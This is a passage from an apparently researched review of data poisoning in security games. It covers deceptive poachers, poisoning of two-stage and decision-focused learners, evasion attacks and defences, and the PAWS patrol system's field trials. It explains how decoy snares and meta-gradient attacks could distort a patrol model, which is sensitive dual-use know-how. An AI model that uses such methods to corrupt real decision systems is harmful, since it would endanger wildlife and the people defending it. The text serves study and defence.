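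The guarantee also holds only if the attacker never makes large mistakes. If a careless attacker struck B in the first trial above, Clinch would calculate that B needed a coverage of at least about 1/3, when the correct figure is 1/4. It would then search the wrong range in all its later trials. An attacker with a λ of 0.55 would make that mistake about a third of the time.

Haghtalab and colleagues point out that existing algorithms for attackers who choose imperfectly are not robust to deliberate errors. A park with both careless and deceptive poachers would need an algorithm that handles both. That algorithm could fit a quantal response model and still delay its response to new data. The delay would give an impatient attacker less reason to lie, but the regret bound would no longer apply.

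## Since 2022: poisoning models trained for good decisions

Most of the defenders in the previous sections use two-stage learning, which first fits the model for accuracy and then uses it to plan. Decision-focused learning instead adjusts the model's parameters according to how good the resulting plans are. Researchers applied this approach to security games in 2019, and a 2022 study tested whether an attacker can poison models trained this way.

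### Why accuracy can mislead a defender

In *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019), Perrault, Wilder and colleagues proved that two equally accurate models can lead to plans of very different quality. For example, in the two-target game, a success at A is worth 3 to the attacker and a success at B is worth 1, so A makes up 0.75 of the total. Suppose the defender faces a perfectly rational attacker and estimates A's share slightly too low or slightly too high.

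| Estimated share of A / B | Coverage of A / B | Target attacked | Loss if both targets matter equally | Loss in the zero-sum game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 / 0.25 (correct) | 0.75 / 0.25 | A | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.70 / 0.30 | A | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.80 / 0.20 | B | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Both wrong estimates have the same squared error, so training for accuracy does not favor either. But the attacker goes to whichever target the defender has undervalued. If the defender loses 1 at either target, it is much better off undervaluing A, where it still has most of its coverage. In the zero-sum game, it is better off undervaluing B, where an attack does less harm.

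Large errors can also be harmless. In an example from the paper, one guard protects three targets that matter equally to the defender and are worth 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to the attacker. The best plan covers each of the first two targets half the time. Estimating the attacker's values as 0.5, 0.5 and 0 leads to the same plan. An estimate of 0.38, 0.38 and 0.24 has errors a fifth as large, but it moves 12% of the coverage to the third target and raises the defender's loss from 0.50 to 0.56.

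Perrault and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on the defender's expected utility. The network predicts how attractive each target is from features such as animal counts or distance to the park's edge. Training follows the slope

$$\frac{\partial U^d}{\partial \hat{q}} = \frac{\partial U^d}{\partial x^*}\;\frac{\partial x^*}{\partial \hat{q}}$$

where $\hat{q}$ is the list of predicted attack probabilities and $x^*$ is the plan computed from them.

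The factor $\partial x^* / \partial \hat{q}$ measures how the plan changes with the predictions. The planning problem can have several local maxima, so the researchers approximate it near the solver's answer with a quadratic problem whose derivatives are easy to compute. The factor $\partial U^d / \partial x^*$ measures how the defender's utility would change under a different plan. The defender cannot read this from the record, which contains only attacks against the plan actually played. But SUQR's exponent adds the effect of coverage to the attractiveness of the target, so a defender who knows the weight on coverage can remove that effect from the recorded attack frequencies and substitute that of any other coverage.

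In simulations with 8 or 24 targets, 100 features per target and 50 training games of five attacks each, the decision-focused defender got a higher median utility than the two-stage one. The two-stage defender caught up as the data grew, and did better when there were few features. The researchers also used the choices of human players that Nguyen, Yang and colleagues had recorded in 2013. In tests on these data, the decision-focused defender's advantage peaked at 28% with 8 targets and 66% with 24 as the number of attacks per training game varied. The utilities are negative, so these percentages presumably compare gains over a simple plan that treats all targets as equally attractive. The difference was statistically significant with 24 targets and borderline with 8.

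The decision-focused models had a 2 to 20% higher test error when predicting the players' choices. In further simulations, they made smaller errors at the targets that mattered most to the defender's result and larger ones elsewhere. *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* gives a more general reason why such training can help. A two-stage learner must choose in advance which statistic to predict, usually an average, while end-to-end training can adapt this choice to the decision.

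### Would poison still work?

Decision-focused models may be harder to poison. To look careless, a deceptive attacker has to strike targets that are poor for it. If those targets also matter little to the defender, decision-focused training may give the false attacks little influence. An attacker that knows this can choose poor targets that matter to the defender, but this leaves it fewer ways to deceive.

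However, training maximises an estimate of the defender's utility, and that estimate comes from the same record of attacks. If a tenth or a fifth of that record is misleading, training will favour plans that work well against an attacker population that does not exist.

Training for decisions gives no protection in the zero-sum game from 2020, in which ten deceptive attacks on B joined 37 honest attacks on A and 13 on B. A single λ can reproduce any split between two targets, so the plan that looks best on this record is the one the two-stage defender computes, which always puts the guard at A. The two methods differ only when the model cannot fit the record exactly, and training for decisions could then help or hurt the defender.

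The advantage of decision-focused learning is also clearest when data is scarce, which is when a poisoner needs the fewest attacks. In training games with five attacks each, one deceptive attack per game is a fifth of the data.

### Three learners and an attacker who edits the data

Kinsey, Tuck and colleagues (2022), in *An Exploration of Poisoning Attacks on Data-Based Decision Making*, tested the matter by experiment, in what they believed was the first study of poisoning in such systems. Kinsey's 2024 dissertation sets out the methods in full. The task is more general than a security game. A learner sees features u, has to predict an unknown quantity θ, and chooses a decision x that maximises a utility f(x, θ). The study covers three kinds of learner:

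- The two-stage learner trains a neural network to predict θ with the smallest squared error, then solves for the best decision.
- The decision-focused learner uses the same parts, but trains the network on the utility of the decisions. It has to solve the decision problem for every training record each time it goes through the data.
- The "simple joint" learner uses a network that outputs the decision directly, with a special layer that keeps decisions within the constraints. It never predicts θ. This often works badly, because networks have trouble learning to solve optimisation problems, but the researchers wanted to know whether it could serve as a cheap practice target.

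The attacker here differs from a deceptive poacher. It adds no records of its own, and instead makes a small change $\epsilon_i$ to the features of every existing record i, within a fixed limit. It wants to spoil the decision in one particular future case. Against the two-stage learner it solves

$$\min_{\epsilon}\; f\big(x^*, \theta^{target}\big)$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad x^* \in \arg\max_x f\big(x,\, g(u^{target}, w^*)\big), \qquad w^* \in \arg\min_w L(D_\epsilon, w)$$

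Here $g$ is the network, $w$ its parameters, $D_\epsilon$ the altered training data, and $L$ the training error. In a park, this attacker would be an intruder who alters the stored animal counts or terrain data so that the rangers misjudge one area.

### Following a change through training

Like GAMBO, the attack improves the changes in small steps and moves them back within the limits after each one. The slope has four factors:

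$$\frac{df}{d\epsilon} = \frac{df}{dx^*}\;\frac{dx^*}{dg}\;\frac{dg}{dw^*}\;\frac{dw^*}{d\epsilon}$$

The first and third are routine. For the slope of the decision with respect to the prediction, the researchers use the implicit function theorem, as GAMBO does, because the decision problems in the study are convex. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so for the last factor they differentiate each training step in turn, the approach already described for repeated games. If a step subtracts a multiple δ of the slope $G = dL/dw$ from the parameters, the result is

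$$\frac{dw_t}{d\epsilon} = \frac{dw_{t-1}}{d\epsilon} - \delta\left(\frac{\partial G}{\partial \epsilon} + \frac{\partial G}{\partial w_{t-1}}\,\frac{dw_{t-1}}{d\epsilon}\right)$$

and repeating this from the first step to the last gives the effect of a changed feature on the finished model. The literature calls the result a meta-gradient.

A made-up example shows why the attacker should follow the whole training run. Suppose the training data is a single record with feature 1 and label 2, and the model predicts w times the feature. Training starts at w = 0 and halves the remaining error at each step, so w goes through 1, 1.5 and 1.75 on its way to 2. A slightly larger feature makes the early steps bigger, so after one step the slope of w with respect to the feature is +1. But with a larger feature, a smaller w is enough to match the label, so the slope falls to 0.5, then −0.25, and approaches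 −2 as training continues. An attacker who followed only the first two steps would therefore change the feature in the wrong direction.

A constraint on the decision can also hide the effect. Suppose the learner picks x to minimise $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2 - \theta x$, where $\theta$ is its prediction. The best decision would equal the prediction, but x is capped at 1.5. A model that predicts 2 will choose 1.5, and small changes to the prediction don't change the decision. The slope of the decision with respect to the prediction is therefore zero, so the attacker can't use it to work out which way to push the prediction.

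An attack on the decision-focused learner is much harder to compute. The learner's training steps already contain the gradient of each record's best decision, and the attacker has to differentiate these gradients again. This amplifies small numerical errors from training, and the gradients often vanish or explode.

### What the attacks achieved

The study attacked each learner with one method. Against the simple joint learner it used MetaPoison, a technique from image recognition. MetaPoison takes several copies of the model at different stages of training, follows each for only two training steps at a time, and averages the slopes. The attacks on the other two learners followed training from the start. The researchers also tested the poison made for the simple joint and two-stage learners on the other learners. Each result is an average over five random seeds, and the paper shows the damage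 in charts without giving the numbers.

The synthetic problems had 250 or 750 training records and a decision objective of the form $\tfrac{1}{2}x^T Q x - \theta^T x$, where Q penalises large decisions. MetaPoison barely hurt the simple joint learner, and its effect on the other two learners followed no clear pattern. The attack on the two-stage learner did much more damage, and the same poison also hurt the decision-focused learner. Direct attacks on the decision-focused learner sometimes worked well but were unreliable. Adding constraints to the decision problem changed the results with no simple trend, perhaps because some constraints block the attacker's slope, as the cap does in the example above.

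For the portfolio problem, the researchers used prices of 50 large American stocks over 500 time steps, from a data set covering 2004 to 2017. The learner predicted returns and how strongly stocks move together, then divided its money to balance expected return against risk. The attacker altered the raw price history, which changed both the features and the prediction targets. Poison made for the two-stage learner often transferred to the decision-focused one, though inconsistently. Direct attacks on the decision-focused learner did more damage on average than attacks on the two-stage one.

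The matching problem used Cora, a collection of 2,708 scientific papers described by 1,433 keywords. The collection was split into 27 groups, each with 50 papers on each side. The learner predicted which papers cite each other and used those predictions to match the two sides. Again, MetaPoison did not transfer, poison made for the two-stage learner did, and the decision-focused learner looked more vulnerable to direct attack.

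That apparent vulnerability is hard to interpret because the decision-focused learner started from higher scores. Without an attack, it scored between 2.65 and 4.59 on the matching problem, while the two-stage learner scored between 2.37 and 2.90. On the portfolio problem, the decision-focused learner scored −0.005 to −0.094 and the two-stage learner −0.32 to −0.65. As Kinsey and colleagues point out, the decision-focused learner's score had more room to fall. A larger drop does not necessarily leave it with a lower score than the two-stage learner.

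Attackers who could make larger changes often did less damage to the decision-focused learner. This cannot be true of the best possible attacks, because an attacker allowed larger changes can still make smaller ones. The search for attacks must have stopped at poor local solutions, so the measured damage is only a lower bound on what the best attack could do. Better searches may be possible for simpler models. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) uses global optimisation, which looks for the best solution overall, to poison logistic regression, a model closely related to quantal response.

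The comparison between learners is also incomplete because MetaPoison was tested only on the simple joint learner. Its failure as a practice target could therefore be due to the learner or to MetaPoison. Kinsey and colleagues suggest that techniques from image recognition may not suit decision problems. Following only two training steps may also have contributed to the failure.

A decision-focused learner is difficult to attack directly because of the computations the attacker has to do, but an attacker can avoid them by poisoning a two-stage copy. Defenders should therefore not be very reassured by the difficulty of a direct attack.

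### From portfolios to patrols

None of the three test problems involves patrols or an opponent who reacts. A stock's return does not depend on whether this investor buys it, and whether two papers cite each other does not depend on how the learner matches them. Poachers watch where patrols go and move in response. Perrault and colleagues had to estimate how attackers would respond to plans nobody had tried, and poisoned attack records corrupt these estimates too, an effect the 2022 experiments do not test.

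The planning problem also differs, because the test problems were all convex, while the objective in planning against quantal response can have several peaks. The attacker could get slopes from the local approximation of Perrault and colleagues, but the poisoned plan might jump to another peak, where these slopes no longer apply. The attacker in these experiments can also change every record, which a deceptive poacher cannot do. The damage measured in these experiments is therefore a poor guide to the damage poisoning would do in a park.

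The method of differentiating through training carries over, as Nguyen and Sinha showed with repeated games. Attackers in those games often kept part of their gain even when they assumed the wrong behaviour model, and attacks on two-stage learners have also transferred to decision-focused ones. So a park that secretly switched to decision-focused training would probably still be vulnerable to deception designed for a two-stage defender.

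### False inputs and shifting labels

An intruder can also leave the training data alone and falsify the features that a finished model receives, for example by reporting animals that are not there just before the rangers plan their patrols. Researchers call this an evasion attack. Farhat (2023), in *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning*, tested ten decision-focused methods and a two-stage baseline against it. The attack shifts every feature by the same small amount, in the direction that makes things worse:

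$$\tilde{z} = z + \epsilon\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_z J\big)$$

J is the prediction error in one version and the regret in the other. Regret is how much worse the decision is than the best one.

One test was a knapsack problem, in which the learner predicts energy prices and picks the most valuable half-hour slots within a capacity limit. Models that made good decisions before the attack withstood the attack on predictions best and the attack on decisions worst. All the models held up fairly well on a portfolio problem and on finding the shortest path across maps from a video game. Farhat noticed that the models' predictions were close to the true values in these two problems but far off in the knapsack problem. He proposes that a model is fragile when it reaches good decisions through inaccurate predictions.

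The decision-focused models of Perrault and colleagues fit that description, since they predicted attacks less accurately but produced better plans. If the hypothesis holds for security games, they would be more vulnerable to an intruder who falsifies features to influence the patrol plan. The experiments cannot show whether a two-stage defender would be safer, because Farhat attacked the two-stage baseline only through its predictions.

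In *Modeling Robustness in Decision-Focused Learning as a Stackelberg Game*, Johnson-Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023) have the learner choose its model anticipating noise in the labels, the quantities it learns to predict. They report that this makes both decision-focused and two-stage learners more robust, and that the best decision-focused solution still outperforms the best two-stage one. A longer paper from the group, *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Predict-Then-Optimize Frameworks* by Johnson-Yu, Finocchiaro and colleagues (2023), studies labels that an adversary shifts, and according to Farhat it proves bounds on decision quality.

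This is closer to deception in security games than altering features is, because in those games the labels are the attacks. But a defender who prepares for the worst shift of a given size has to know that size, just as a defender using the 2021 counter-plan has to know the ratio of deceptive to honest attacks.

*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) also uses a Stackelberg game, in which the learner repeatedly trains against an opponent who corrupts labels. It proves that training reaches the game's equilibrium if it starts close enough. The proof does not show how well the resulting model would plan patrols.

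### Newer attacks and defences

Work since 2025 has extended the attacks to other decision systems. Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025), in *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, poisoned networks that learn to set the output of power plants, which grid operators otherwise do with an optimisation program. They compared three designs, one of which repairs the network's schedule afterwards, since a poisoned network may propose one that the grid cannot carry out. A patrol planner who used a network instead of an optimisation program could likewise get a plan that needs more guards than the park has.

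A poisoner also needs a good copy of the defender's model. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) shows how an outsider can reconstruct a prediction model from the decisions it leads to. As a defence, the system sometimes alters decisions that are close to switching between two options, because these reveal the most about the model. The paper bounds how much worse the altered decisions can be. In its experiments, the defence made the copies less accurate for the numbers of observations tested. It would protect a park only partially at best, since poison designed for a rough copy can still work against the original model.

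Several defences address unreliable data in general. *Robust Losses for Decision-Focused Learning*, by Schutte, Postek and Yorke-Smith, proposes training objectives that depend less on individual noisy outcomes. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) trains models to minimise average regret over the worst cases instead of over all cases. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) looks for decisions that stay good when the size of the prediction errors is unknown, as it is for a defender who cannot tell how much of their record is false.

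*Online Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) considers conditions that change over time and gives what it describes as the first provable guarantees for decision-focused learners that update after every round. Its learner finds out after each decision how well every alternative would have done. Rangers see only the attacks that followed the patrol plan they used, so they would have to estimate the results of other plans with a model of attacker behaviour, and a deceptive attacker can distort those estimates.

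Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026), in *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data*, repair the training data itself. Their learner has a large set of records with some corrupted labels and a small set known to be clean. It works as follows:

1. It fits an ordinary model to the large set.
2. For each clean example, it finds the model's decision and the alternative that would most easily replace it, such as the second-shortest route.
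3. It estimates how giving each training record more weight would move the model towards or away from that switch. If the decision was right, records that make it more stable score well. If it was wrong, records that undermine it do.
4. It gives each record a weight proportional to $e^{c\Psi_j}$, where $\Psi_j$ is the record's average score and c is a small constant, then fits the model again.

The best version repeats this five times. In the tests, the researchers added random noise to 30% of the labels in random linear programs and to 20% in shortest-path problems. For comparison, they also tested SPO+, a decision-focused method that starts from the ordinary fit and then trains for decisions on the clean examples. The table gives the average regret on new cases, and figures are comparable only within a column.

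| Training | Random programs | Shortest path, linear costs | Shortest path, mildly nonlinear | Shortest path, strongly nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit, corrupted data | 0.356 | 1.003 | 0.572 | 0.348 |
| Ordinary fit, then SPO+ on clean examples | 0.367 | 1.004 | 0.541 | 0.320 |
| Reweighted data | 0.345 | 0.944 | 0.486 | 0.290 |
| Ordinary fit, all labels clean | 0.279 | 0.851 | 0.397 | 0.234 |

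Training for decisions reduced the harm only in the two columns on the right, where a linear model had to approximate nonlinear costs. It undid 18 to 25% of the damage there, but did not help when the model had the right form. Reweighting undid about 15% of the damage in the random programs, 39% in the linear shortest-path problem and about half in the nonlinear ones. With a small neural network, five rounds of reweighting did slightly worse than the ordinary fit, because errors in the estimated influence of each record built up. A single round of a simpler weighting worked better.

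These results are the most direct evidence so far on whether training for decisions protects against bad data. They suggest that Zhang and colleagues' clean examples help more when used to check the other records than when used only for extra training. But the noise was random, and the accompanying theorem that corrupted records tend to receive lower scores also assumes that records are corrupted at random and in a direction that doesn't depend on the fitted model. A deceptive attacker would choose which records to corrupt and in what direction. It could look for false records that score well on the clean examples but spoil the plan for an area that none of those examples covers. The method also requires a linear decision problem, and planning against quantal response is not linear.

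The clean set is the hardest part for a park to supply. In the shortest-path tests, it held 100 examples alongside 400 training records. With 500 training records, reweighting did worse than the ordinary fit when there were very few clean examples, and worse than a model fitted to the clean examples alone when there were many. A park with 400 unexplained snares would need about 100 more that rangers had traced to their makers and knew were not meant to mislead. If rangers could recognise deceptive snares, tracing a random sample of 100 would also let them estimate the deceptive share, which the 2021 counter-plan needs. If the true share were one in six, the estimate would be accurate to within about seven percentage points.

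## What field data and deployed patrol systems can show

Wildlife protection is a good place to look for a real case of model poisoning, because researchers have published both the data behind a deployed patrol model and the results of testing it with rangers. The main studies of PAWS, the ranger patrol system mentioned at the start, describe no poacher who tried to mislead it. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, since the studies didn't look for deception and their data could hardly reveal it. It isn't evidence about ports, airports or policing, where the records differ and the question remains open.

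### How PAWS turns patrol records into patrols

Rangers carry GPS devices and log the people, animals, snares and campsites they come across. Their records go into SMART, a program that parks use to manage patrol data. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) used such records from Murchison Falls and Queen Elizabeth national parks in Uganda and from Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. The study divided each park into cells of one square kilometre and time into periods, usually of three months. For each cell and period, it listed features such as elevation, distance to roads and villages, and how far rangers had patrolled there in the previous period. It labelled a cell positive if rangers found signs of poaching and negative if they did not.

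Positive labels are rare. Over six years, Murchison Falls had 2,602 (14.3% of its records), Queen Elizabeth 937 (4.7%) and Srepok only 155 (0.36%).

A negative label may only mean that rangers missed a snare. PAWS therefore trains several models, most of which leave out negative labels from cells where rangers patrolled less than a certain distance. They all keep every positive label, because a snare that rangers found was certainly there. On data from later years, this method raised the model's AUC by 0.10 on average. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a cell with recorded poaching above one without, so guessing gives 0.5. The version used for planning had an average AUC of 0.70 to 0.78, depending on the park.

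This makes sense when the errors are unintentional, but it would help someone trying to poison the data, because a decoy snare planted for rangers to find produces the kind of record that PAWS treats as most reliable.

The planner then looks for routes that start and end at a patrol post and lead to as many detected attacks as possible. It counts every detected attack equally, so a decoy would count as a success, and rangers who kept finding decoys would take them as confirmation of the model's predictions.

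PAWS no longer uses the behaviour models that most published attacks target. *Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first version used SUQR and later ones used Bayesian networks, decision trees and Gaussian processes. These later models have no λ, so feigning a low λ has no direct counterpart in them. In the repeated games of 2023, attackers who assumed the wrong model often kept part of their gain, but those tests covered only models related to quantal response.

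Kong and colleagues' own model, WildFlow, separates the chance that poaching occurs from the chance that rangers notice it. Suppose it gives a cell a 30% chance of poaching this month, and rangers have a 20% chance of noticing any poaching on each visit. After three visits without a find, the chance of poaching is still 18%, but a single find raises it to 100%. Correcting for missed snares therefore makes each find more decisive, including one that a poacher arranged.

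On historical data from the two Ugandan parks, WildFlow scored 7.0% and 10.2% higher than the best alternative on an accuracy measure suited to rare events. Kong and colleagues have not yet tested it in the field but propose pilots as a next step.

### Who reviews the suggestions, and where PAWS stands

People review the model's predictions before patrols act on them. In an undated post for SMART, program manager Monica Harris describes a visit to the Rio Bravo reserve in Belize, where PAWS researchers went through a risk map with rangers and managers. The rangers already knew some of the high-risk areas, and other high-risk areas were off the trails. The researchers present PAWS as a supplement to rangers' expertise. They also used the visit to learn what the model was missing. Poachers at Rio Bravo hunt with firearms rather than snares.

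Such a review might catch a suggestion that makes no sense in the field. It is less likely to catch a good deception, because rangers base their judgement on what they have found, and a decoy that misleads the model could mislead them too.

Xu and colleagues planned in 2019 to bring PAWS to more than 800 protected areas through SMART, and a beta version later became available with SMART 7. *Patrolling LEM*, an undated web page from the Wildlife Conservation Society (WCS), one of the groups behind SMART, directs PAWS users to the SMART support forum. According to Mongabay's *Flagship conservation platforms SMART and EarthRanger join forces in new tech partnership* (2026), SMART is merging with EarthRanger, a program for real-time monitoring, into a new product called SERCA. The developers expect to begin rolling out SERCA before the end of 2026 and to phase out SMART gradually. The article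 does not mention PAWS, so it is unclear whether SERCA will include it.

According to the article, SMART is used at 1,200 sites in more than 100 countries, but these sites use it to record patrols, not to plan them with a learned model. A WCS research director in Guatemala told Mongabay that parks collect a lot of data but very few people analyse it. Poachers can't poison a model where none is fitted, but they could mislead a manager who sends patrols wherever rangers last found snares in the same way.

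### What the field tests measured

The earliest PAWS test sent rangers to two rarely patrolled areas of Queen Elizabeth park that the model predicted to be hotspots. Xu and colleagues call the result inconclusive because the test had no control group. A second test in the same park covered 27 areas that the model rated as either high or low risk. It lasted eight months according to *AI for Social Impact* (2020) and five according to Kong and colleagues.

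The 2019 study had a stronger design. The researchers chose blocks that rangers had seldom patrolled, sorted them into high, medium and low predicted risk, and did not tell the rangers each block's risk level. In Srepok, the park manager helped narrow the choice, for example by asking for blocks near roads. The table shows how many of the patrolled cells had signs of poaching that rangers found.

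| Trial | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | 6 of 18 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 10 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | 17 of 36 | 7 of 34 | 1 of 13 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 14 of 42 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 36 |
| Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019 | 7 of 22 | 2 of 25 | none |

The differences between risk groups were statistically significant in both parks. However, rangers in Murchison Falls walked further per cell in the high-risk areas, which gave them more chances to find something. In the first trial there, they found something in about 8 cells per 100 km in the high-risk areas and about 16 in both the medium and low ones. In the second trial, the high and medium areas both had about 8, and the low ones had 2. The evidence from Srepok is better because patrol effort was similar across the groups and the model still separated them clearly.

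Rangers in Srepok also removed more than 1,000 snares in the first month, compared with 200 or 300 in a typical month. This comparison has no control group, the same objection Xu and colleagues raise against the earliest test.

These trials provide little evidence about poisoning. If poachers had badly distorted the model with decoys and then stopped planting them, the model would probably have ranked the areas less accurately. But if they had kept planting decoys, rangers would have found them in the areas the model rated as high-risk, and the trial would have counted as a success.

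### Why the record could hide a deception

Rangers find only a small part of what poachers leave behind. In *Experimentally assessing the effect of search effort on snare detectability*, Ibbett, Milner-Gulland and Beale (2020) measured how likely searchers were to find snares in Keo Seima Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. Local guides set 886 harmless snares where a hunter might put them, and teams searched 0.25-square-kilometre plots for 15 to 90 minutes. In an hour, or about two kilometres of walking, a searcher had a 20% chance of finding any given snare. Another half hour added about ten percentage points.

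At that rate, a searcher would have to walk about 8 km to find a fifth of the snares in one square kilometre. In the three parks that Xu and colleagues studied, average patrol effort was between 1.75 and 3.96 km per cell. The rate may be higher in the Ugandan parks, which are more open than a Cambodian forest, but patrols would still miss many snares.

The missing snares are also not a random sample. Harmsen and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing law enforcement monitoring data and research data*, point out that rangers can observe poaching only where their patrols overlap with the areas poachers use, and nobody knows how large that overlap is. If rangers find nothing, the poachers may have given up, moved elsewhere or hidden their snares better.

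When rangers find few of the snares, a deceptive poacher could have much more influence than their share of the snares suggests. Suppose honest poachers set 500 snares and rangers find 10% of them. If another poacher sets ten decoys beside a path that rangers use, and the rangers find them all, that poacher has set 2% of the snares but accounts for a sixth of those found. In the two-target example from 2020, the same deceptive share of the data was enough to move the guard. The poacher can also keep their real snares out of the record by setting them where patrols seldom go, an option that the theoretical models leave out.

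Older patrol records would be little help in spotting a deception. Kong and colleagues train on at most three years of data, even when a park has many more, because staffing, prices and land use change so much that earlier years are poor predictors.

An independent survey would be a better check. Ibbett and colleagues mention one from 2011, in which researchers systematically searched more than 2,200 km of Keo Seima and found 1,300 snares at 140 locations. A poacher could not easily plant decoys for searchers whose routes don't depend on past finds. If such a survey found much less snaring in areas PAWS rated high-risk than ranger records suggested, the park would have reason to investigate, though uneven patrols could produce the same gap.

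### Reacting to patrols and misleading a model

Poachers do seem to react to patrols. Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security*, looked for this in seven years of patrol records from Queen Elizabeth park. They modelled the chance that rangers detect poaching in cell i as a logistic function of

$$z_i + \gamma\, a_i^{(t)} + \beta\, a_i^{(t-1)} + \eta \sum_{j \in N(i)} a_j^{(t-1)}$$

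Here $z_i$ is the cell's attractiveness to poachers, $a_i^{(t)}$ is the patrol effort there in period t, and N(i) is the set of neighbouring cells. Without the neighbour term, the coefficient on past effort, β, was negative for all five combinations of time periods tested, ranging from −0.04 to −0.31. One more unit of past effort (on the study's normalised scale) was therefore associated with 4 to 26% lower odds of finding poaching. The coefficient on past effort in neighbouring cells, η, was positive, which suggests that poachers moved from patrolled cells to neighbouring ones.

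The researchers describe this as the first clear evidence of deterrence from real poaching data. But rangers remove the snares they find, so a heavily patrolled cell may have fewer left to find the next month even if no poacher has changed plans. The data also cannot distinguish poachers who left from those who hid their snares better.

Interviews give some support to the idea that patrols deter poaching. In *Evaluating synthetic substitutes to reduce illegal harvesting and support species recovery*, 16 of 22 interviewees considered patrols a key reason for a recovery in leopard numbers, partly because they made arrest seem more likely. Many of the 22 were wildlife officials or conservation staff. Their views matter because patrols produce few direct results. *Detecting deterrence from patrol data* describes arrests and snare finds as so rare that deterrence is often assumed to be the main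 way patrols reduce poaching.

None of this shows that poachers try to mislead anyone. A poacher who avoids a heavily patrolled valley is doing what every model in this literature predicts an honest attacker would do. A deceptive poacher would have to knowingly set snares in a worse place to change where rangers go later.

The placement of a snare might help show whether it is a decoy. The guides in Keo Seima reported putting 66% of their snares near water, 44% on animal trails and 44% near tracks or droppings, with some snares in more than one category. A row of snares near none of these would look odd, but a beginner could also have set it, and a careful deceiver would put decoys near water. Testimony from informants or arrested poachers would be much stronger evidence because it could reveal what the poacher intended.

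### What a poacher would have to know and control

The optimal attacks in the theoretical work require detailed knowledge of the defender's records, payoffs and learning method. A poacher could get some of this from public sources, since Xu and colleagues put the 2019 PAWS code online and described the features and the training period. But the patrol records came from wildlife authorities and conservation groups, so a poacher would probably need an informer to see them.

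Local people can observe some of the patrolling. *Wildlife laws monitoring as an adaptive management tool in protected area management* describes Kakum Conservation Area in Ghana, where rangers lived in eight camps in communities around the edge, with at least five rangers in each. Neighbours could plausibly see when a patrol left and how many rangers went. They would not see the route inside the forest, which rangers had learned to vary, so they could only guess at the coverage of any particular area.

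A poacher can also check which of their snares are missing, but estimating patrol coverage this way would take a long time. A poacher with 20 snares in one area would lose two on average if rangers find 10% of snares, and four if they find 20%. Either loss could easily happen by chance at either rate, and an animal or another poacher might have taken some of the snares.

A crude lure requires much less knowledge. The poacher only needs to know that rangers patrol more where they have found signs of poaching, which is true in most parks whether or not they use a model. The poacher could plant decoys where rangers will find them, wait for the next patrol plan, and hunt somewhere else.

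The number of decoys a poacher would need to supply a sixth of all positive labels depends on the park. If positive labels are spread evenly over the years, a three-year training set from Murchison Falls contains about 1,300 of them, so the poacher would have to add 260. Each decoy would have to be in a different cell or period, because several finds in the same cell and period produce only one label. In Srepok, 16 decoys would be enough. The model for the Srepok trials used only dry-season records, so about eight would supply a sixth of its positive labels. Nobody has tested how far eight decoys would move the patrols, but the parks with the fewest recorded attacks look easiest to poison.

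Poachers have less incentive to deceive rangers than the models suggest. The 2021 study by Xu and colleagues cites an estimate that rangers remove only about 10% of snares, so a deception that kept rangers away from all of a poacher's real snares would save only about one in ten. Poachers also risk arrest when they plant decoys near patrol routes. Decoys make more sense for poachers who mainly want to keep rangers away for a few nights, such as a group hunting elephants with guns.

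Smugglers might be better placed, since a group that sends many consignments learns what happened to each one. It could sacrifice cheap goods on one route to draw inspectors away from another. Whether this would work depends on how much inspectors rely on past seizures when they plan, and how soon they revise their plans.

### Planning for uncertain predictions

Several planning methods allow for errors in the attacker model. They might cover some of the errors a poisoner causes, although none was designed for deliberate deception.

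The method in the 2019 study makes patrols cautious where the model is unsure. For a cell v with patrol effort $c_v$, the planner values a patrol at

$$U_v(c_v) = \big(1 - \beta\, \nu_v(c_v)\big)\, g_v(c_v)$$

where $g_v$ is the predicted chance of detecting poaching, $\nu_v$ is an uncertainty score between 0 and 1, and β sets how cautious the planner is. (This β has nothing to do with deterrence.) Xu and colleagues report that it increases detection of snares by 30% on average, but rangers did not measure this in the field. It is a calculation that scores both the cautious and the ordinary plan with the cautious formula. The cautious plan is the one that maximises this formula, so it was bound to come out ahead.

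The method guards against errors from scarce data. In Murchison Falls, uncertainty was highest in the southeast, where rangers had hardly patrolled. Decoys produce a different kind of error. They add records that agree with each other, so the model may make wrong predictions with low uncertainty. With β = 1, a cell with a predicted chance of 0.3 and an uncertainty score of 0.2 is worth 0.24. If decoys raise the prediction to 0.5 and lower the uncertainty to 0.1, the cell is worth 0.45, and patrols move there.

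Cautious patrol planning can even help a poacher who stays out of the patrol records. Under a cautious plan, rangers go even less often to places they seldom visit, so the model stays uncertain about those places and the poacher can keep hunting there. Xu and colleagues note that a park could instead send patrols to uncertain areas to collect data. This would also make it harder for a poacher to predict where rangers will never look.

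The 2021 study plans for a range of possible attackers instead. Its algorithm, MIRROR, looks for the patrol policy π that solves

$$\min_\pi \max_{z \in Z} \big( r(\pi^*(z), z) - r(\pi, z) \big)$$

where Z contains an interval for each uncertain parameter, such as the attractiveness of a cell, r is the expected amount of wildlife at the end, and $\pi^*(z)$ is the best policy if the parameters are z. The difference in brackets is the regret. MIRROR chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which is usually less pessimistic than the maximin strategy.

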